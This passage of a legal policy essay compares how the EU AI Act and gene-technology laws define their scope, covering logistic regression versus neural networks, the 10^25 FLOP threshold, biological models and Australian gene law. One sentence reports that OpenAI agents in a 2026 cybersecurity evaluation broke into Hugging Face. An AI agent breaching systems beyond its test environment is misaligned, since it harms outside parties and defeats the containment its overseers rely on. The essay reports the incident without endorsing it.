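The first is a checklist written by the bank's staff, which refuses anyone with debt payments above 40 percent of income or more than two missed payments. The second is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* that the applicant will default:

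p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx + cy))

Here *x* is the share of income that goes on debt and *y* is the number of missed payments. The computer finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the bank's past loans. If those values are −5, 5 and 0.6, the sum in the brackets is −0.95 and *p* is about 28 percent. The bank refuses anyone whose *p* is above 10 percent. The third program is a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers instead of three, trained on the same past loans. All three programs refuse the loan.

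| Program | April 2021 draft | Final Act, read with the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's checklist | Arguably AI, as a knowledge-based system; if so, high-risk | Not AI |
| Logistic regression | AI, high-risk | Probably not AI |
| Neural network | AI, high-risk | AI, high-risk |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the Omnibus deferred the duties for Annex III uses such as credit assessment. High-risk duties therefore will not apply even to the neural network until December 2027. After that, the bank could avoid them by choosing a different program, although the use and the effect on the applicant would be the same.

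The logistic regression is the hardest case to justify. It derives a model from data, which is the mark of inference under recital 12. It also has no clean mathematical boundary with a neural network, because the simplest network, with a single artificial neuron, can use exactly the formula above. Meyers and colleagues remark that the guidelines are less technologically neutral than the Act, and this example supports their point.

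The exclusion has some merit. Anyone can read the three numbers in the formula and see why the bank refused the loan, which is rarely possible with a large neural network. Banks have also used such formulas for decades, and the EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects whatever technique a company uses. But a simple formula can also discriminate, for instance by giving weight to an applicant's postcode. If lawmakers wanted to exempt systems that people can easily understand, they could have made that the test.

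### Should the law define AI at all?

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, complained in 2023 that the draft violated technology neutrality. It argued that the real concern was machine learning systems that nobody can interpret, and that the draft also covered many systems that needed no new rules. This objection is inconsistent, since a law aimed only at uninterpretable machine learning would single out a technique even more. A broad definition also adds little burden for most developers when the heavy duties depend on use. But the think tank had a point about the boundary between AI and other software, because it isn't neutral to regulate a neural network but not a checklist that can do the same harm.

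Schuett's *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* makes the more radical argument that lawmakers should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to set a law's scope, because the existing definitions fail the most important requirements for a legal definition. It proposes that lawmakers instead identify the risks they want to reduce and define the main causes of those risks. A cause might be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as physically interacting with the environment.

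Under Schuett's approach, a rule for the loan example could cover every automated credit decision, including the checklist. Annex III already comes close to this, except that software has to meet the definition of an AI system before the list of uses matters. The weakness of Schuett's approach is that lawmakers have to know which risks they are worried about, which is hard when a model can do thousands of different things, some of which its developers did not anticipate.

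### General-purpose models and the 10^25 threshold

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Act was under negotiation. The draft was written for AI systems with an intended purpose, but the model behind ChatGPT could write code, summarise contracts or answer medical questions, and other companies could build their own products on it. The legislators therefore added separate rules for general-purpose AI models. France, Germany and Italy had initially resisted stricter rules for the most powerful models because they thought the Act should regulate applications, not the technology itself.

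Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many other systems. Providers must generally document these models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, test it against attacks, secure it and report serious incidents. Meyers and colleagues note that providers of other general-purpose models have no duty under the Act to report incidents, even if someone dies.

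A model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. This is a product trigger. But capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 presumes them when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. For a typical language model, developers can estimate the total with a short formula:

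training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or word fragments in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP.

A general-purpose model above the training-compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model does not pose such a risk, but the Act allows this argument to succeed only "exceptionally". The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as test results, the number of users and the kinds of data the model can handle. The Commission can change the threshold itself without a new law.

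None of this specifies how general a model has to be to count as general-purpose. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give an indicative test, which a model meets if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A language model with one billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would be right at the compute threshold. The Commission called compute an imperfect proxy and gave examples of models that pass 10^23 FLOP but are too narrow to qualify, such as one that only transcribes speech. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

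### The gap for biological models

The condition about output types fits chatbots and image generators but not models that generate DNA or proteins. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released Evo 2, a model with 40 billion parameters trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the formula above, its training used roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twenty times the indicative threshold. But on a plain reading Evo 2 does not meet the output condition, because it generates DNA sequences, which are not language in the ordinary sense, images or video.

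A biological model can be dangerous without being general. In 2025, researchers used models from the Evo family to design working viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses are harmless to people and may be useful in medicine, but a model that could design working viruses that infect people would be a serious concern. For this reason, the Arc Institute had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data.

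The Commission could still decide that such a model is general-purpose, because its test is only indicative and Evo 2 can perform many different tasks within biology. If the model does not qualify, the Commission cannot designate it as a systemic risk, however dangerous it is, because that power covers only general-purpose models. Annex III doesn't list biological design either. The Act also doesn't apply to models that developers make and put into service solely for scientific research.

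By contrast, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because officials expected biological models to become dangerous at a smaller scale. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### How well does compute track capability?

Supporters of using compute cite evidence that language models improve predictably as developers train larger ones on more data. Compute is also a single number that developers can estimate before training, when there is no finished model to test. Supporters mostly want to use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny.

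Meyers and colleagues, whose project had support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, accept that the industry wanted a measurable criterion but urge the EU's AI Office to reconsider the thresholds. They expect companies to put effort into calculating or gaming the number that could have gone into addressing the risks. More importantly, developers can now improve a model without making it much bigger. In distillation, for example, a small model learns to reproduce the answers of a much larger "teacher" model. Under Recital 111, compute used to generate synthetic training data counts towards the total, but the recital does not mention the compute used to train the teacher.

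The strongest evidence for this criticism comes from Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic and lead author of an influential 2020 paper on how language models improve with scale. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

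That figure is the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Some of the world's most capable models therefore seem to fall below California's threshold. They may well exceed the EU's, as a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would, but Kaplan's statement does not show how many were under 10^25. It does show that a fixed number can stop identifying the leading models within about a year. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, which suggests that outsiders cannot easily check the number without the developer's records.

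Lowering the threshold would catch more of the efficient models, but also more large models that are no longer close to the frontier. The Commission's power to designate individual models is therefore important, because it lets the Commission consider what a model can do. The presumption is still useful for finding candidates with little effort.

Regulators could also measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike compute, loss would reflect better algorithms as well as larger training runs. But it is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a limit based on loss alone would miss whatever they gain there. Regulators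 would also need developers to cooperate, and Kaplan acknowledges that developers rarely share this kind of data.

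## What the crop case has been used to argue about AI

Few authors directly compare the regulation of gene technology with that of AI, and those who do draw opposite lessons. Four researchers in the United States cite EU GMO law as a warning against rules that single out a technique. A legal scholar writing about Australia wants AI lawmakers to learn from that country's gene technology law, which deliberately singles out a technique.

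### GMO law as a warning

Alex Denoon and Julian Hitchcock, two life-sciences lawyers, made an early comparison between GMO and AI regulation in Bristows' *Can AI regulators learn from the life sciences?* (2021), a few months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. They thought the EU had adopted its GMO directives too early, to guard against dangers that were still theoretical, and had burdened precise gene editing while exempting organisms with random mutations. But transgenic crops were already on the market when the EU passed the 2001 Directive. The problem with gene editing arose later, because the legislature was slow to revise the Directive.

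Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, object instead to using a technique as the trigger for regulation. A rule about a technique covers too little if another technique can do the same harm, and too much if harmless systems use the same technique. It also gives companies a reason to switch techniques. EU law targeted recombinant DNA, they write, so seed producers used radiation and chemicals to get similar traits, at a risk that may be comparable or even greater. They call such workarounds "perverse innovations", a term from the legal scholar Dan Burk, and conclude that AI rules should generally target uses and their effects.

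The history supports only part of this. Breeders began deliberately causing random mutations in the 1950s, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene-edited crops declared GMOs in EU court ruling* (2018), so they did not develop the method to avoid a 2001 law. The legislature didn't overlook the method either, since it explicitly exempted it. The Court held in 2018 that random mutagenesis produces GMOs, so the Directive's duties would apply to them without that exemption.

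The exemption may still have made the old method more attractive. Wang and colleagues rely on articles from 2007 and 2013, including a Bloomberg story headlined "Mutant Crops Drive BASF Sales Where Monsanto Denied". The French lawsuit offers further evidence that they do not mention. The herbicide-resistant seeds at issue came from random mutagenesis, while a transgenic variety with the same trait would have needed an authorisation. This fits their account but does not show how many companies would otherwise have chosen genetic engineering.

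The 2018 ruling then denied the exemption to newer methods, so breeders could not avoid the Directive by switching to CRISPR. A court can therefore stop some workarounds. But the ruling also gave breeders a reason to use radiation instead of a more precise tool, which is arguably a better example of a perverse incentive than the one Wang and colleagues chose.

The AI Act may create a similar incentive, although Wang and colleagues do not draw this parallel. The bank in the loan example could probably avoid the high-risk duties by replacing its neural network with a logistic regression.

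### Technique-based rules as a last resort

Wang and colleagues do not reject technique-based rules altogether. They note that a compute threshold is objective, applies equally to every developer and lets regulators act before anyone deploys a dangerous system. They would accept such rules under three conditions:

1. Technology-neutral rules are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe and plausible, and it stems from the existence and configuration of the technology.
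3. The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

They illustrate the first condition with nuclear safety, where penalties after a meltdown would come too late. For the second, they suggest that fake intimate images of real people might justify mandatory filters in image generators. For the third, they mention bans on facial recognition. Supporters of these bans think the danger of surveillance outweighs any gain in security.

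Wang and colleagues do not apply these conditions to gene-edited crops, but small edits would probably not meet them. Canada shows that a country can regulate plants by their traits, and the EU's food safety experts found no additional hazards from the new techniques. The case for technique-based rules is stronger for general-purpose AI. Wang and colleagues accept that it might help someone create a pandemic, and that regulators cannot wait for this to happen. But compute is a crude way to identify such a model because it does not measure what information the model can provide about viruses.

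They also warn that a compute threshold could cover harmless climate models. That is a fair objection to a threshold used alone, but the AI Act's threshold applies only to general-purpose models.

### Australia's gene law as a model

Yusoff, in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* (2025), compares the AI Act with Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 and prefers the Australian law. The Australian law defines gene technology as "any technique for the modification of genes or other genetic material". Nobody may make, breed, supply or possess a GMO unless the activity falls into a permitted category, such as licensed work or notified low-risk work. An independent regulator assesses the risks with advice from technical and ethics committees, and does not weigh them against economic benefits.

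Under the AI Act, providers mostly classify their own systems, and most duties begin when a system approaches the market. Yusoff therefore calls the AI Act a product trigger and the Gene Technology Act a process trigger. In Yusoff's view, the process trigger has the advantage of covering research before a product exists, while the risks are still unknown. Yusoff is mainly concerned with health care, where, for example, a note-taking tool might count as minimal-risk yet put false information into a patient's record that a doctor later relies on.

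Yusoff draws on the third review of Australia's National Gene Technology Scheme (2018), which set out the arguments on both sides. Supporters of a process trigger said that it lets the regulator monitor products with no history of safe use, that the public favours caution, and that most countries regulate gene technology this way, which helps trade. Supporters of a product trigger said that risk lies in the organism, that treating identical organisms differently is unfair and impractical, and that a process trigger covers too much harmless work.

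The reviewers recommended keeping the process trigger "at the present". One reason was that Australia already had several product regulators working alongside the gene technology regulator, and reviewing the whole system would be slow and expensive. Australia has no AI licensing scheme to preserve, so this reason does not apply to AI. The argument about unknown risks does, and it resembles the precautionary defence of the 2018 EU ruling.

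Australia's scheme is also less purely a process trigger than Yusoff's label suggests. The technique determines whether the law applies, but the organism's properties help determine how strictly, so some people call the scheme a hybrid. Australia has exempted the simplest gene edits, in which the cell repairs a cut without a template, according to ISAAA's *Report Highlights Gene Editing Regulations in Australia* (2024). The EU Court had placed the same edits under full GMO law.

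Yusoff concedes that the Australian approach would probably curb innovation and the uptake of AI, but thinks a rights-based law should accept this. The number of AI projects is a harder problem. Since 2001, the regulator has assessed 944 applications in its two main licence categories, or about 40 a year, and the scheme has handled just under 15,000 low-risk notifications. Much of the work is done by committees inside universities and companies, which numbered 231 at the last count, and Yusoff suggests similar safety bodies for AI in places such as hospitals. But many programmers routinely train or adapt models. A definition of AI as broad as Australia's definition of gene technology would cover students' homework unless lawmakers wrote exemptions, and people would then argue about the exemptions, as they did about the word "mutagenesis".

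The Australian government has not taken Yusoff's advice. It proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, but Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, writes that the process "evaporated" after a cabinet reshuffle in May 2025. That December, the government chose to rely on existing laws, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*.

Australia changed direction again on 15 July 2026. Pearls and Irritations' *Australia's new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a national framework, an Office of AI and mandatory standards for data centres. The government plans to bring a bill to Parliament in early 2027. Baker McKenzie expects the standards to cover large data centres, artists' rights and responsible use (*Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026). The details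 are still open, but the plan is very different from a regulator that licenses AI research.

### Method, properties and use

People often say that lawmakers should regulate the product, not the process, but they use these words differently. Yusoff calls the AI Act a product trigger mostly because its duties begin when a finished system nears the market. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) instead calls the Act a clear example of "process and standards-based regulation", because of the procedures it prescribes. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), "process regulation" means any rule about how developers do their work, and nutrition labels are an example from the food industry.

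The term "product-based" is not much clearer in biotechnology. According to *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), by the US biotechnology commission NSCEB, American policy directs agencies to regulate products by their intended use, not by how they were made. The commission calls this approach "product-based", although a product's use is different from its properties.

It helps to separate three possible triggers:

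| Trigger | Crops | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Radiation, gene editing or gene transfer | Machine learning or handwritten rules; training compute |
| Properties | DNA and traits, such as herbicide tolerance | Capabilities, such as finding software flaws |
| Use | How farmers grow and spray the crop | Deployment in lending, hiring or policing |

"Use" in AI law differs from "product" in crop law. Plant scientists who ask for product-based rules usually mean rules about a plant's properties, whereas people who want AI law to regulate applications and leave the technology alone mean rules about use. A herbicide-tolerant plant already has its trait when the seed is sold, but a language model becomes part of a recruitment system only when somebody builds or uses it for that purpose.

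The EU's crop reform gives little direct support to use-based AI rules because it shifted the focus from the method used to make a plant towards the plant's properties, not its use. The French ministers' point about growers' practices (paragraph 22) came closer to an argument about use, but the judges did not adopt it.

Wang and colleagues' example has the same limitation. It is evidence against using a technique as the trigger for regulation, but does not show that regulators should look at uses instead of capabilities. Their separate argument for focusing on uses is that the same general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents or screen tenants, and each use has its own risks, so a rule for the model itself would be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". This argument is convincing for housing or credit, where a regulator can examine a particular decision.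 It is weaker when a capability would be dangerous in many people's hands, because the first harmful use could be a disaster.

### How closely AI resembles crops

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yusoff tests the analogy in detail, so most of a closer comparison has to be inference.

A laboratory can sequence a plant's genome and check the changes against the EU's criteria. A developer can read every number in an AI model but cannot tell from them everything the model will do. Wang and colleagues explain that testing has limits too, because a general-purpose model has no single task and its behaviour changes with the user's instructions and any further training. A credit model, by contrast, has one task, so testers can set aside some past loans, compare the model's predictions with what happened, and get a result that others can reproduce.

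Sequencing doesn't show everything a plant will do in a field either. The EU avoided this problem by asking whether the plant's DNA changes resemble those that nature or conventional breeding could produce. That test works because an edited crop has conventional relatives that farmers have grown for years.

Some AI systems have a comparator as well. A regulator can compare a loan program with a human loan officer or the bank's old checklist. But there is no obvious conventional version of a model that can do thousands of tasks. Leicht similarly argues in *AI Is Not A Product*, without using the crop case, that asking whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers makes sense, but that such comparisons are less useful for a technology that people hope will change the world. Biologists may face the same difficulty. Some participants in the Australian review worried that future synthetic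 organisms would have no unmodified parent to be compared with.

Regulators can more easily establish how a developer trained an AI model than how a breeder produced a gene-edited crop. An ordinary laboratory can make a small gene edit, which may leave no trace of the technique, but a large training run needs a data centre. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a run of 10^25 operations occupies about 3,200 chips for three months. The developer and the data centre's operator can both keep records of that. Regulators still depend on those records because the finished model does not reveal the total number of operations, but they have fewer places to look. Wang and colleagues go too far when they say regulators can easily verify compute, since anyone without access to the records has to estimate it.

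Yusoff's argument is most persuasive on harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August 2026 investigation by the evaluator METR. The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Crop law covers more of this stage, because a breeder needs permission for a field trial. In Australia, the rules also cover GMOs in the laboratory.

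Leicht likewise objects that product rules miss models that companies use only internally, and would rather regulate developers and their inputs, including data and compute. Leicht accepts that this approach would allow some preventable harm, such as scams. But a law can cover development inside a company without singling out a technique. For example, it could require secure containment whenever a developer tests an agent's ability to break into computers, however the developer built the agent.

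The Court's concern that gene editing would produce many more new varieties, much faster (paragraph 48), also has a counterpart in AI. The Counter's *Europe is going to regulate gene-edited organisms* mocked the Court's reasoning as letting breeders develop anything, as long as their technique is unlikely to work. That criticism is fair if each new variety is harmless, but with AI the volume itself can do damage. Wang and colleagues think image generators may need technique-specific rules partly because they produce fake intimate images cheaply and at scale, which makes the images harder to detect and remove. AI can also spread faster than seed, since a company can run thousands of copies of a new model on the day it is released.

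### Who can update the rules

Changing the list of exempt techniques under Directive 2001/18 required new legislation. The new rules start to apply in July 2028, ten years after the 2018 ruling. The 2026 Regulation should be easier to keep current because the Commission can revise the DNA criteria itself.

The Commission has similar powers under the AI Act. It can change the compute threshold and add high-risk uses after considering factors listed in the Act. Changing the definition of an AI system or the list of banned practices still requires new legislation. That need not take a decade, since the EU passed the Digital Omnibus less than two years after the Act entered into force.

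Australia puts broad definitions in its Act and exclusions in separate regulations, which the government can change more easily. As an example, Yusoff cites the 2011 reforms, which allowed many clinical trials of genetically modified cell therapies to go ahead with a committee's review instead of a licence. Experts credit the reforms with attracting trials to Australia.

Larger reforms have been much slower. The third review appeared in 2018, but the government did not consult on new regulations until January to May 2026 and still had to finish drafting the bill, according to the National Gene Technology Scheme's *Proposed amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001*. The bill would let the regulator add certain gene-edited plants to a register of GMOs that need no licence, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Proposed changes to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001*.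 The department's *Consultation on the Gene Technology Amendment Regulations* proposes moving more of the scheme into regulations and rules so that the scheme can keep up with the science.

CropLife complains in *Amending the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2026) that more than eight years of review have become a regulatory problem and discouraged investment. This delay weakens Yusoff's case for the Australian scheme as a flexible model, because the regulator can adapt its decisions to each project but has to wait for politicians to change the scheme's basic structure.

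Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who study technology governance, think lawmakers should expect to revise AI rules as they learn more. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, they argue that lawmakers can act and then correct their mistakes, so they don't have to choose between adopting the wrong rules now and waiting until the problems are clear. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser acknowledge that institutions tend to prefer stability.

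However, making rules easier to improve also makes them easier to weaken. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser mention that commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the Commission's plan to revise the AI Act. The requirement to publish evidence before changing the crop criteria offers some protection against weakening them. The AI Act sets a looser condition for changing its compute threshold, which the Commission may do when necessary to reflect the state of the art.
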